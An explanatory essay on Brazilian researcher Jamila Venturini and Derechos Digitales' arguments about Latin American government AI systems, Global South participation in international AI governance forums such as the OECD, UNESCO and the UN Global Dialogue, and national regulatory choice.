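# Jamila Venturini on the Global South's place in international AI governance

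## Jamila Venturini and the bodies that set international AI norms

Jamila Venturini is a Brazilian journalist and researcher who studies how Latin American governments use artificial intelligence (AI) and how much say the region has over international AI rules. She and J. Carlos Lara run Derechos Digitales, a non-profit that has worked on human rights in digital settings across Latin America since 2005. She also writes more broadly about the Global South, which she sometimes calls the "Global Majority", meaning the countries of Latin America, Africa, Asia and the Pacific outside the rich industrial group. That rich group, the Global North, is home to most leading AI firms and to many of the initiatives for governing AI. Derechos Digitales is part of civil society, meaning organisations independent of governments and companies, such as rights groups, unions and community associations.

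Venturini worked on education and privacy before AI. She studied journalism at the University of São Paulo. An early author page, Internet Policy Review's *Jamila Venturini*, lists her as a researcher at the law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas in Rio de Janeiro, where she coordinated a project on privacy. By then she had written a book on open educational resources in Brazil and co-written another on human rights in the contracts of online platforms. A later biography, OECD's *Jamila Rodrigues Venturini*, adds a master's degree from FLACSO Argentina, a graduate school of social sciences, and doctoral studies at the University of Campinas. She also sits on the board of Lavits, a Latin American network that studies surveillance, technology and society, and belongs to the Tierra Común collective.

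### Four public systems, four countries

The research behind her later work on international rules began much closer to home. Velasco Fuentes and Venturini (2021), in *Decisiones automatizadas en la función pública en América Latina*, compared four systems that Latin American public bodies had recently adopted to sort people, cases or data. They took one from each of four countries:

- In Brazil, the national employment service had an agreement with Microsoft to profile unemployed workers and match them to vacancies and training.
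- In Chile, Alerta Niñez ("childhood alert") used administrative records to rank children by their estimated risk of suffering a violation of their rights, so that local offices could step in early.
- In Colombia, PretorIA labelled and summarised rulings to help the Constitutional Court choose which *tutela* cases (claims for the protection of fundamental rights) to review.
- In Uruguay, the Coronavirus UY phone app tracked symptoms, offered remote consultations and warned users of contact with infected people.

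Researchers living in each country gathered the material in the second half of 2020, using a common template. Because of the pandemic, they relied heavily on documents, press reports and formal requests for public information.

They found that no public body had carried out a prior human rights impact assessment, which examines how a system may affect people's rights, both before and during its use. Public consultation was limited. In Brazil, the designers ran user research with 80 people, but nobody consulted the existing council that oversees spending on employment policy and includes citizen members. In Chile, the only known consultation consisted of interviews with five experts. Parents there signed a consent form that did not mention the ranking of their children.

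The Chilean case also shows how such a system can cause unintended harm. Its data came largely from families that had already dealt with public programmes. Poorer children therefore had more data recorded about them and could rank higher, which risked stigmatising them, while abuse in richer households could go unnoticed.

Some of the four cases were more worrying than others. Uruguay had a working data protection authority and let citizens request the app's source code. PretorIA was a modest tool, and Velasco Fuentes and Venturini could not infer from the available information that it affected anyone's rights. They chose the cases for variety, and at least one was still a pilot. The study is good evidence that safeguards were missing but weaker evidence of harm, since most of the harms it describes are potential.

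In *Final Considerations and Recommendations in the Comparative Report*, an English version of the conclusions, Venturini and Velasco (2021) asked for independent data protection agencies and for public participation, evaluation and audits. They argued that efficiency can never justify violating rights, even where a government has shown that the system is efficient.

### From public services to international forums

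Velasco Fuentes and Venturini had already noted in their introduction that developed countries led in setting AI norms, with Latin America largely absent. Venturini drew the connection more fully in a signed comment for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group. In a report on how Inter-American human rights standards apply to governments' use of AI, EFF (2024) concluded that Latin American states were deploying AI systems with "insufficient legal safeguards". It then invited five organisations from the region to respond.

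In the comment, which EFF published alongside four others, Venturini wrote that AI "advances stealthily" in sensitive areas of public policy while governments propose to regulate it in line with global trends. She said that states in the region already have human rights obligations under the Inter-American system, whether or not they have a special law on AI. She also said that the region has to take an active part in the debate on regulation, starting from its own history, context and social demands.

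The comment leaves a step unstated. If governments write their AI laws to fit a global trend, the people who set that trend have some influence over how government databases affect a Brazilian job-seeker or a Chilean child. So an organisation that wants better safeguards at home has a reason to be present where the trend begins.

Derechos Digitales judges government systems by the human rights test of legality, necessity and proportionality. A restriction on rights must have a basis in law, be needed for a legitimate aim and go no further than that aim requires. For a system like Alerta Niñez, an analyst would check whether any law authorises scoring children, whether the scoring is needed to protect them, and whether it uses more data than that purpose requires. By the time of the comment, the organisation had completed six case studies and was about to release four more. Venturini reported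 that "multiple shortcomings persist". The monitoring itself was difficult because some public bodies were not meeting their duties on access to information.

Tomás Pomar, of the Argentine group ODIA, described much the same obstacle in the EFF collection. He wrote that the manufacturer of Buenos Aires's facial recognition system still refused to show its datasets after ODIA had won a court ruling. All five contributors are advocates selected by EFF, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate surveys would be, though a court ruling is harder to dismiss. In a submission to the Inter-American system's Special Rapporteur for Freedom of Expression, Derechos Digitales (2026) described an accelerating spread of AI through the public sector, including in health, justice, education and welfare.

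### Who said what

The texts that bear Venturini's name differ in how directly they represent her views. She alone signed the EFF comment, and only texts like that are treated here as her own statements. The 2021 study has two authors, so its claims are attributed to both. APC, the Association for Progressive Communications, interviewed Venturini and Lara together and printed a single set of answers, which are attributed to them jointly.

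*Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice* (Mendes, 2024) reports on a three-day meeting that Derechos Digitales held with Lavits, Tierra Común and other partners in Rio de Janeiro in August 2024. Mendes drafted the report from the discussions of the academics and activists present. Venturini edited it and supervised it with Lara. Points from the body of the report appear here as Mendes's account of what participants said, but Venturini co-wrote the foreword with Fernanda Bruno and Paola Ricaurte. In it, the three place AI in a region marked by centuries of extractivism, an economic pattern in which a region supplies raw materials, data or cheap labour while most of the gain goes elsewhere.

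Derechos Digitales makes its organisational submissions, like the one from 2026, under its own name. A co-director has presumably approved most of them but may not have written them.

### The forums and their legal force

At the Rio meeting, Venturini and a colleague, Lucía Camacho, discussed where AI rules are debated. Mendes lists nine main forums, including the G20 group of large economies and the Organization of American States. The ones described below matter most for Venturini's argument, and none of them can legally bind a government.

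Many forums that set international AI norms use a multistakeholder process, in which companies, civil society and technical experts take part alongside governments. Participants can still have very little influence. Venturini criticizes the forums largely for the gap between merely taking part and meaningful participation, which requires a real chance to shape the agenda and the outcome.

The **OECD AI Principles** are part of the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first standard on AI agreed between governments. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has 38 member countries, most of them rich. An expert group of more than 50 people, including some from civil society and trade unions, did the preparatory work in four meetings. The OECD Council adopted the text on 22 May 2019, changed its definition of an AI system in November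 2023 and revised it more widely in May 2024. The five principles cover inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety and accountability. The Recommendation is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to carry it out. It also encourages regulatory interoperability, which means making different countries' AI rules compatible so that compliance in one country counts in another. G20 leaders, some from countries outside the OECD, welcomed a version of the principles in June 2019.

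Seven of the 47 current adherents to these principles are Latin American countries. Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Mexico are members of the OECD. Colombia joined only in April 2020 and Costa Rica in May 2021, according to OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*, so Chile and Mexico were the region's only members when the Council adopted the text. Argentina, Brazil and Peru adhere to the principles without being members, as the OECD recorded in a 2024 report to its Council. The OECD opened accession talks with all three in January 2022, and OECD (2025) still listed them as accession countries. Membership matters because the Council, which adopts and revises the text, is made up of members, although the OECD credits the 2024 update to the adherents as a group.

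The General Conference of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) on 23 November 2021. According to Parlasur (2026), the parliament of the South American trade bloc Mercosur, 193 member states support it, so it also reaches Latin American countries with no link to the OECD. It covers eleven policy areas, including data, gender, labour and the environment. In the preamble, the member states acknowledged that low- and middle-income countries had been "underrepresented in the AI ethics debate". They agreed to apply the provisions "on a voluntary basis", so governments can ignore them without breaking international law.

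The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body; Derechos Digitales calls it the AIAB) began work in October 2023 and published its final report, *Gobernanza de la IA en beneficio de la Humanidad*, in September 2024. It was a temporary group of experts from different sectors who served in a personal capacity and could only advise. Their proposals included a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue.

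The Advisory Body also counted which countries take part in seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles. It found that 118 countries took part in none, including 25 of the 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. The region's other eight countries took part in at least one, and seven of those eight should be its OECD adherents.

**The Global Digital Compact** is a UN agreement on digital cooperation, including AI governance, which member states adopted at the Summit of the Future in September 2024. It is a General Assembly resolution, so it carries political weight but isn't legally binding. Governments negotiated it, though other groups lobbied them. Venturini and Lara told APC that Derechos Digitales had worked with APC to promote feminist principles and human rights proposals from a Global South perspective. The UN still invites endorsements on its *Global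 Digital Compact* page.

In the Compact, governments committed to creating an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 and, on 12 February 2026, appointed its 40 members for three years from more than 2,600 candidates. The UN reported that the United States had asked for a recorded vote on the appointments. Guterres noted in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they serve in a personal capacity, as the Advisory Body's experts had. The members include a Mexican national. Their main task is to write an annual report assessing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Governments do not have to act on the report.

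The panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN forum for governments and other participants that grew out of the Compact and first met in 2026. The Dialogue is open to every UN member state, including the Latin American countries that are not OECD members, but it has no power to make binding rules.

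## The argument that the Global South is present but has little influence

Venturini hasn't set out in one place her argument that people from the Global South get into AI forums and then have little say there. Pieced together from her statements, the Rio report and her organisation's submissions, it goes roughly like this:

1. People whom AI systems affect should help decide the rules for those systems.
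2. Civil society from the Global South can enter most of the forums that discuss the rules, but seldom shapes the agenda or the outcome.
3. The rules therefore tend to follow the interests of a few countries and companies.
4. So the forums should change their procedures.

Venturini argued under her own name that affected people should be heard. The claim about weak influence is based mostly on the Rio discussions. The bluntest claim about whose interests the rules follow is in *Intervention at UNESCO on AI Governance*, an unsigned Derechos Digitales text from April 2026. The organisation wrote that the corporate interests of a few countries have mostly guided the conversation, and that those countries then press others to follow their models. It said that research shows this but cited none.

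### Two statements on the Global Digital Compact

While the UN was preparing the Compact in 2023, the diplomats leading the work held thematic sessions called "deep dives". Venturini (2023) addressed the session on internet governance on 13 April, in *Statement by Derechos Digitales at UN Global Digital Compact*. She spoke a week after an attack killed or injured several children at a Brazilian school. Early investigations suggested that people had organised some recent attacks through social media, and she said the platforms' engineers could not always have predicted such uses. She argued that technology companies could not solve the problem alone and that the people and communities affected needed a voice in the response.

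Part of Venturini's reasoning is that designers don't foresee everything people will do with a system. The rest is about fairness. She said automated systems in Latin America had led to the arrest of innocent people and kept others from social assistance when they most needed it, though she gave no figures.

She wanted the Compact to build processes that do not "replicate power imbalances" and to make standard-setting bodies and development banks consider outside input. She said this should start with the drafting of the Compact. She also asked the UN to strengthen the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a UN forum open to all sectors, so that its discussions could guide global policy.

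Venturini (2023) submitted a second text titled *Statement by Derechos Digitales at UN Global Digital Compact* to the session on human rights on 8 May. She submitted it in writing because the session ran out of time for some of the scheduled speakers, including her. This is weak evidence for her earlier point that marginalised groups are "left out of participation in decision-making", since it was only one session and other speakers lost their slots too. In the statement, she asked for human rights impact assessments and audits, and for responses to online violence that meet the test of legality, necessity and proportionality. She also called on officials from governments and international organisations to engage in the IGF and its regional and national meetings, where civil society already takes part.

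Member states adopted the Compact sixteen months later, and its general language included much of what Venturini wanted. *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a letter signed by Derechos Digitales and 31 other organisations, quotes the Compact's call for "the meaningful participation of all stakeholders" in governing AI. Lara Castro, Derechos Digitales' public policy director, cited another paragraph that ties international cooperation on AI to human rights law in *Intervention at the Stakeholder Consultation for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Many other groups had lobbied for similar wording, so the match doesn't show that Venturini's statements caused it.

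Those passages don't specify how a forum should choose its speakers or what it must do with the comments it receives. In 2026 the signatories were still asking for such procedures, which they presented as a way to carry out promises that governments had already made. Governments set up the Global Dialogue to host the UN's new AI discussions instead of giving that job to the IGF.

### The Rio map of forums

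When Venturini and Camacho mapped the forums in Rio, they also asked how open each one is to civil society. Mendes (2024) writes in *Inteligencia artificial, derechos humanos y justicia social*, the Spanish edition of the report, that most of the forums let civil society in, but nobody can easily tell how a contribution is supposed to take effect. Mendes calls civil society's participation "artificial". Cost and language keep activists from participating fully. Governments and large companies dominate the discussions, and some of the bargaining happens in secret bilateral talks that outside groups cannot attend.

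An organisation can face several of these barriers in turn. It might raise the money to travel, follow a draft in its third language and submit a careful comment, and still find that two governments have settled the matter privately.

The number of forums makes this worse. Besides the nine in the main table, participants named eight more, from the World Trade Organization to regional development banks, and Mendes adds three linked to UNESCO, including a business council that Microsoft and Telefónica chaired at the time. A regional non-profit can't follow all twenty as a large company can, and the participants advised setting priorities. Derechos Digitales ran a session on the subject at a UN meeting in July 2025. The session description in ITU's *Defending Our Voice* (2025) added visas and weak influence over agendas to the list of barriers.

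In the table, Mendes says the Compact process has little effective participation by civil society. (The English edition mistranslates the Compact's name as "Digital Global Impact".) Mendes is much more favourable about the IGF, whose AI policy group holds monthly meetings that civil society can join and has produced a governance framework oriented to the Global South.

The map summarises the experience of people who work in these forums, which is some evidence. But it doesn't count speakers or follow any Southern proposal through a forum to see where it was dropped, which is the evidence a claim about influence needs. The report also includes a case that counts against the claim. Mendes writes that civil society managed to advance the debate on gender and diversity in the Global Partnership on AI, an initiative linked to the OECD whose members are mostly Northern countries. Paola Ricaurte,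 who co-wrote the report's foreword with Venturini, co-led a guide on the subject there.

### UNESCO and the OECD

UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology helps governments check how prepared their countries are to use AI ethically. In Rio, participants cited Chile as an example of how to carry out the assessment, because several public bodies had worked together and the government had consulted interested parties. But the government had not consulted civil society or properly communicated the measures it was taking. Mendes doesn't name those who were consulted or include the government's account.

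The case only partly supports Venturini's argument. Officials of a Latin American government left civil society out, and a change of procedure in Paris or Geneva would not necessarily have stopped them. The case does show why the Recommendation's lack of legal force matters. Local organisations have to press for its application, which is hard when they learn of the assessment only after it has taken place.

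The criticism of the OECD is much less detailed. According to the Spanish table, the OECD's work on AI principles emphasises economic development, and the OECD has a civil society group on the digital economy. Elsewhere Mendes writes that forums in general tend to put economic and technological matters ahead of social and ethical ones. Venturini does not seem to have published a fuller criticism of the OECD. Since the OECD's principles cover human rights and democratic values, the criticism can only be about emphasis.

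### Countries outside the main initiatives

The best numbers on representation come from the Advisory Body's count of participation in seven AI initiatives. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven. The 118 countries that took part in none divide by UN regional group as follows.

| Regional group | Countries in the group | In none of the seven | Share |
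|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 | 89% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 | 81% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 | 76% |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 | 0% |

The regional figures correctly add up to 118 of 193 countries, but the choice of initiatives partly determines the result. One of the seven is a statement by ministers of the G7, a group of seven large rich economies, so only those countries could be counted in all seven initiatives. Another is the G20's set of principles. The UN report states that the sample leaves out regional initiatives, the UNESCO Recommendation and two 2024 General Assembly resolutions on AI. Southern countries are most likely to appear in these.

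Even so, the gap between 0% and 89% is too large for selection alone to explain. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations, from international AI summits in 2023 and 2024, were not limited to members of an existing group, but most countries in the Global South endorsed neither.

The count measures which governments were absent. A government that signs a finished text counts the same as one that helped to write it, and civil society isn't counted. The count therefore supports a simpler complaint than Venturini's, that most Southern governments were not part of these initiatives.

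### The remedies, and what the 2026 Dialogue did with them

Derechos Digitales (2024) proposed most of its remedies in a submission to the Advisory Body in March 2024 and repeated them before the first Global Dialogue, which took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the meeting drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 organisations and companies. The organisers had received 1,532 written submissions.

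**Remote participation** would help people who can't get a visa or pay for a flight. Derechos Digitales asked for hybrid meetings with procedures that treat online and in-person participants equally. The UN held virtual consultations beforehand, and the Internet Society's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the event as hybrid, with an official stream and an online side event. It is unclear whether remote participants could speak in the main sessions or only watch.

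**Open selection of speakers** means publishing the criteria so that outsiders can check who got a place and why. The Dialogue partly did this. United Nations (2026) describes an open call for co-leads of the four thematic discussions, which drew 366 expressions of interest. The criteria included expertise and geographic balance. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, chose the co-leads and published their names, but not the reasons for each choice. Ministers from Costa Rica and Trinidad and Tobago each co-led a discussion. None of the four co-leads from outside government came from a Latin American organisation; they were a co-founder of the company Yellow.ai and the heads of DiploFoundation, Partnership on AI and Lawyers Hub Africa.

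A third request was that **civil society nominate its own representatives** through existing channels around the IGF, but the co-chairs did not hand over this choice. The concern is tokenism, because an organiser who picks the speakers can choose people who make a panel look diverse but have no wider group behind them.

Finally, Derechos Digitales and its co-signatories wanted a civil society liaison who would work with the co-chairs before, during and after the meeting and perhaps help with their summary. Because the Dialogue doesn't negotiate a text, that summary is its main written result, and helping to draft it would give civil society real influence. The UN's account covers the co-chairs, the secretariat and the thematic co-leads but doesn't mention a liaison.

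The signatories also asked for at least half of the speaking time to go to participants from outside government. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* (2026), published before the letter, had set aside two and a half of the fourteen programme hours for government statements, which everyone else could only "follow". In the thematic discussions, others could speak after the panel if they had signed up. The organisers did pay for some participants from developing countries to travel, with help from three foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry. Lara Castro had asked them to look beyond New York for a venue because of US migration policy, but the 2027 session will be held there.

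Five civil society coalitions published their own assessment, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They praised the co-chairs' stewardship but wrote that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation, and that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly. They asked for better ways for people who could not attend or get the floor to contribute. Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) confirms that the organisation belongs to coalitions that produced and endorsed the assessment, so the assessment is not independent support for Derechos Digitales' argument.

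A small episode provides a more direct test of influence. In March, Lara Castro asked for attention to AI's environmental footprint. The title of the first thematic discussion then listed six dimensions of AI, from social to technical, but not the environment. The chief digital officer of the UN Environment Programme objected from the podium that the planet should not appear only "in the footnotes", according to the session's automatic transcript, United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*. The co-chairs had little room to change the list because it came from the General Assembly's resolution. Since a UN agency could not get its subject into the title either, the omission is weak evidence that the Global South in particular lacks influence.

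### Votes, summits and who speaks for a region

Southern governments have more access than the argument sometimes suggests. Every UNESCO member could vote on the 2021 Recommendation, and four Latin American states belong to the OECD. The region also holds its own ministerial summits on AI ethics. The OECD's *AI initiatives from The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* lists one in Santiago in October 2023 and another in Montevideo a year later, which brought together authorities from fifteen countries and territories. An ambassador from El Salvador co-chaired the first Global Dialogue, and one from Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair the second.

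A defender of Venturini can answer some of this. UNESCO's members voted on a text that governments may ignore, and only two Latin American countries sat on the OECD Council when it adopted the AI principles. The summits help the region's governments agree with each other, but don't oblige anyone else to take their views into account. Ministers can also attend all of these meetings without consulting anyone at home, as the Chilean case suggests. But the OECD principles are voluntary too. If they have shaped more national laws than UNESCO's text has, legal force can't explain the difference, and neither Venturini nor the Rio report offers another explanation.

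NGOs' right to speak for a region is also open to question. In its description on the ITU page, Derechos Digitales wrote that civil society "represents the voices and demands of historically marginalized groups". Nobody elected these organisations, and some of their money comes from the North, including Canadian public funds that helped to pay for the Rio report. Derechos Digitales partly addressed this concern in 2024, when it asked that selected representatives have ties to broader movements, and it repeated in 2026 that they should reflect collective views. Someone still has to judge those ties, and if established NGO networks do so, they may well choose each other.

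It would be easier to defend the more modest claim that NGOs can bring evidence that governments lack or would rather not collect, as Velasco Fuentes and Venturini did with the four public systems. NGOs don't need a mandate to present evidence. Intermediaries are also hard to avoid in practice. According to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue did not admit people acting only in a personal capacity, so a person wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match could have attended only through an organisation.

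A sceptical diplomat who had read the Rio report would probably object that companies already dominate the multistakeholder forums, so opening them further might just give companies more room. The joint letter is open to this objection because its signatories asked for half of the time to go to "non-governmental stakeholders", a category that includes business, and reserved no share for civil society. Aneja and Gupta (2026) also raise doubts about influence in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They note that more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent the largest share, but that it remains unclear how much the suggestions will count. They argue that putting officials, executives and activists in one room does not remove the hierarchy between them.

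The best reply is that the remedies mostly address who can make use of access. Travel money and a liaison matter more to a community association than to a technology company. Aneja and Gupta would go further, adding formal routes for community evidence to shape the Dialogue's priorities and regional meetings with their own mandate and resources. These changes seem more promising than extra speaking time, though the Dialogue would still have no power to enforce its conclusions. Aneja and Gupta also point out that the United States stayed outside the Geneva meeting or at its edges.

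In its 2024 submission, Derechos Digitales wrote that all countries should take part "with voice and vote" in any global decision on AI. This is the one request it has made that would give companies nothing. Equal votes would help Southern governments, including those that don't consult their own civil society. But the Dialogue holds no votes. The UN defends this as a way to let every country take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal negotiation, but it also means that Southern countries can't win a decision there even with a majority.

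## The argument for national choice over AI rules and oversight of foreign funders

On 29 March 2024, Derechos Digitales responded to an interim report by the Advisory Body with a submission that defended governments' freedom to write their own rules at home, even if they can't change the rules abroad. Venturini spoke to the same experts on 21 May at a consultation on Latin America and the Caribbean.

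The submission is unsigned, while the spoken comments are Venturini's own. In *Derechos Digitales’ comments to the AIAB regional consultation on Latin America*, Venturini (2024) repeated several of the submission's requests, sometimes almost word for word. Both texts include requests to the Advisory Body for human rights impact assessments, stronger data protection, bans on some uses of AI and supervision of the international bodies that fund AI. Both also reject "trade-offs" between fundamental rights.

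The passages on regulatory sovereignty, interoperability, tax, competition law and trade agreements appear only in the submission, as do the criticism of "AI for good" and the point about low error rates. Venturini came closest to these subjects in May, when she warned that international pressure was promoting "a narrow understanding of AI governance and regulation", which might endanger unfinished reforms in other fields. The argument for national choice is therefore her organisation's, though she presumably shares it, while she made the case against careless funders herself.

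### Rules that fit the place

The argument for national choice starts from the idea that the same system can be safe in one country and harmful in another. *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial*, a Derechos Digitales submission (Mantilla and Camacho, 2026), summarises a Brazilian example. During the pandemic, the state technology company Dataprev selected recipients of emergency aid automatically by cross-checking government databases. Applicants had to confirm their identity by text message or another electronic channel, even though Indigenous, *quilombola* (descended from people who escaped slavery) and other traditional communities in some states had poor mobile coverage. A certifier in a country with near-universal coverage could have tested the same software without noticing the problem.

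If Brazil had agreed to accept that foreign certificate, it would have had less freedom to act on a harm that only Brazilians could see. Derechos Digitales feared that regulatory interoperability would have this effect. It also expected a "race to the bottom", presumably because rules that every country can accept tend to be weak. It asked the Advisory Body to delete every reference to legal interoperability, "at least until there is enough clarity on its implications". That qualification suggests that it objected partly to the term's vagueness.

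Derechos Digitales argued that governments should keep the power to restrict AI products that are risky in their own setting, place extra duties on companies, tax them and apply competition law to them. Tax and competition law would help countries share in the gains of the digital economy. The organisation also wanted the Advisory Body to recommend against clauses in trade agreements that limit national policy. Such a clause could stop a government from demanding a foreign product's source code, which the government's auditors might need.

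National choice has a limit in this argument. Derechos Digitales wanted international human rights law to be the main basis for assessing AI in every country. A government could then protect people more than that law requires, but not less. On this reading, national choice is compatible with a shared human rights standard, and interoperability is a threat because it could limit how far governments can go beyond that standard.

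Derechos Digitales's detailed proposals fit less well with its argument for national choice. It wrote that countries should make policy "without constraints from any international imposition", but it also asked for global mechanisms to stop the circulation of technology that violates human rights law. It proposed global criteria for judging products, and suggested that the UN tell countries when another country has found a system inappropriate. Shared criteria are already a form of interoperability. The organisation seems to oppose being obliged to accept another country's approval, and its case would have been clearer if it had said so.

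Some governments may also want the freedom to protect people less. Venturini told the Advisory Body that Latin American governments were "deeply" ignoring the test of legality, necessity and proportionality in their experiments with technology. If she is right, national choice could easily produce weak rules. Derechos Digitales relied on local evidence and public participation to prevent this, but it found little participation in its own case studies.

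### Common rules and small states

The UN AI Advisory Body also warned of a "race to the bottom" in its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), but it expected the cause to be a lack of common rules, because governments might then compete by lowering their standards on safety and rights. Both fears are reasonable, and which one comes true depends on the kind of common rule. A shared minimum stops governments from undercutting each other and still lets countries be stricter, whereas a shared maximum makes stricter countries lower their standards. Neither the Advisory Body nor Derechos Digitales gave an example of AI rules moving in either direction.

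Small countries probably have the most to gain from shared minimum rules. A company that dislikes the rules of a country with three million people can stop selling there, and a small regulator will struggle to audit a foreign model alone. The UN AI Advisory Body wrote that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over uses of their technology than most countries acting alone. Businesses, including small ones in developing countries, also told it that inconsistent rules raise their costs. Derechos Digitales acknowledged that countries differ in their capacity to regulate and supervise AI, but mostly proposed that they exchange information and expertise.

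A survey that the Advisory Body commissioned suggests that poor technical infrastructure is a bigger obstacle for poorer countries than incompatible rules. About 70 experts rated the importance of thirteen barriers to using AI for economic activity and development. Poor technical infrastructure came first, with an average of 4.46 out of 5, and the lack of international governance, interoperability and standards came last, with 3.71. The sample is small and 3.71 is still a fairly high rating, but the result weakens the claim that poorer countries urgently need compatible rules to benefit from AI.

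Civil society is divided on this. APC's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a response to the same interim report, lists the harmonisation of "norms and rules" among the tasks of international AI governance, though APC also recognised the need for different regulatory approaches to coexist. The disagreement is between allies, since APC and Derechos Digitales had worked together on the Compact.

In March 2026, Lara Castro moved closer to APC's position by asking the Global Dialogue to contribute to "greater coherence across jurisdictions". Her statement tied AI governance to human rights law, and coherent rules need not be identical, so she did not clearly contradict the 2024 submission. But she didn't explain how coherence differs from the interoperability that her organisation had wanted to delete. Shared minimum protections that any country may exceed would be consistent with both texts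 and would also suit small states.

### Who pays for the systems

Venturini's own argument in May was about money. She said that several worrying systems in Latin America were "a result of international cooperation". She named biometric surveillance, including facial recognition in public spaces, and predictive systems in welfare programmes, and warned that they could lead to discrimination, exclusion and inequality.

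Funders can influence a system before anyone builds it, so Venturini wanted them to support such systems only after a human rights impact assessment and under strict transparency rules. A government that accepted the support would take on similar duties. She also wanted aid agencies, development banks and UN bodies to answer for their part in AI projects, under a global structure with the power to oversee them. She asked that investments in AI meet the criteria of necessity and proportionality, so that they don't take money from more basic programmes.

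SATPE, a system in the Mexican state of Guanajuato that predicts which pupils will drop out of school, is an example of what an assessment might catch. The state's education ministry set it up with the World Bank. Microsoft, the company Nutanix and USAID, then the US government's aid agency, also took part. Mantilla and Camacho summarise 2024 research on the system by Paola Ricaurte and a colleague for Derechos Digitales. SATPE combines records of enrolment, attendance and marks with information about schools and measures of learning. It then produces a list of pupils classified by risk, and their schools are supposed to find ways to keep them.

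The research found that SATPE had made school staff more aware of the problem but had not helped reduce dropout. The ministry's short privacy notice covered operational and statistical uses of data, but it had no provisions specific to SATPE and no explicit safeguards against secondary or discriminatory uses.

An assessor would probably begin with legality, by asking whether such a general notice allows the ministry to rank individual children. To test necessity, the assessor might check whether teachers could find the same pupils from the attendance records they already keep. Proportionality would depend on who sees the list, how long the ministry keeps it and whether a "high risk" label could count against a child later. The World Bank could have required answers before any school received a list. But an assessment on paper could not have predicted that dropout would stay the same, and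 the ministry would have needed a trial or a later evaluation to find that out.

SATPE is good evidence that a development bank backed a system with weak safeguards, but it doesn't show that the World Bank proposed the system or that any pupil suffered discrimination. In Paraguay, the Inter-American Development Bank gave technical support to EmpleaPY, a job portal that the labour ministry launched without first analysing the risks to workers' privacy. About 64,000 people had registered by the time of the research, although staff still reviewed matches between candidates and vacancies by hand.

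Better behaviour by development banks would not affect every system. Mantilla and Camacho mention no foreign lender when they discuss Brazil's emergency aid or Fiscal Watson, an IBM-owned tool that Colombia's prosecution service uses to link similar criminal complaints. A ministry that disliked a bank's conditions could also buy a system directly from a company.

Conditions on loans are also hard to reconcile with national choice. A finance minister could fairly complain that Derechos Digitales opposes foreign rules but wants foreign banks to impose some. Venturini could reply that a bank is responsible for how it spends its own money, and that the conditions would come from human rights obligations the government has already accepted. She didn't say who would run her proposed global supervisor or what it could do to a bank that refused to cooperate. Since it would oversee UN bodies too,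 it would need some independence from the UN.

### "AI for good" and the 1% problem

Derechos Digitales distrusts the phrase "AI for good" partly because SATPE had a worthy aim. The *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) credits AI with "extraordinary potential for good" in its first paragraph. Derechos Digitales replied that this could mislead readers into thinking that technology alone solves social problems. It asked the experts to remove a box from the report and to stop citing anecdotes about beneficial uses. It also worried that governments would use the UN's Sustainable Development Goals as an excuse for systems that violate rights.

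The organisation is right that a good purpose doesn't make a system acceptable. But it went too far in rejecting examples altogether, because some benefits are well documented. The Advisory Body's final report mentions an open database of AI-predicted protein structures, which more than two million scientists have used. An example like this is more than an anecdote, though it can't settle whether a ministry should rank schoolchildren.

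A low error rate doesn't make a system acceptable. Derechos Digitales pointed out that even a system that supposedly gets less than 1% of its decisions wrong can cause harm on a massive scale. Brazil's emergency aid reached 67.8 million people, and 1% of that is 678,000. Mantilla and Camacho don't give an error rate for the programme, but they report that it had no administrative appeal, so people it excluded had to go to court.

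The problem is worse when a system searches for something rare. If police scanned 10 million faces for 1,000 wanted people, using software that found all 1,000 but wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, they would get about 100,000 false alarms. Roughly 99 of every 100 alerts would point to the wrong person.

Human officials make mistakes too, and a system wrong 1% of the time may be an improvement on an office wrong 3% of the time. Derechos Digitales didn't discuss this comparison, but it wrote that the harm depends on the impact of each error, which helps explain why appeals matter. A mistake that a caseworker can correct the next day is much less serious than one that takes a lawsuit to fix.

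### Trade-offs, bans and moratoriums

Venturini wanted officials to follow the Inter-American human rights system and apply the tests of legality, necessity and proportionality, instead of thinking in terms of trade-offs. Officials who weigh trade-offs might accept a loss of privacy if the gain in security seems larger. Under Venturini's approach, facial recognition in a metro station fails if no law authorises it, even if it catches many thieves. Officials compare a system's benefit with the damage to people's rights only if the system is both legal and necessary.

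That final comparison is a trade-off in the ordinary sense, and Venturini herself spoke of "balancing" rights. Her objection makes most sense as a point about procedure. The government has to justify a restriction step by step, and a large benefit can't make up for the lack of a law authorizing the restriction.

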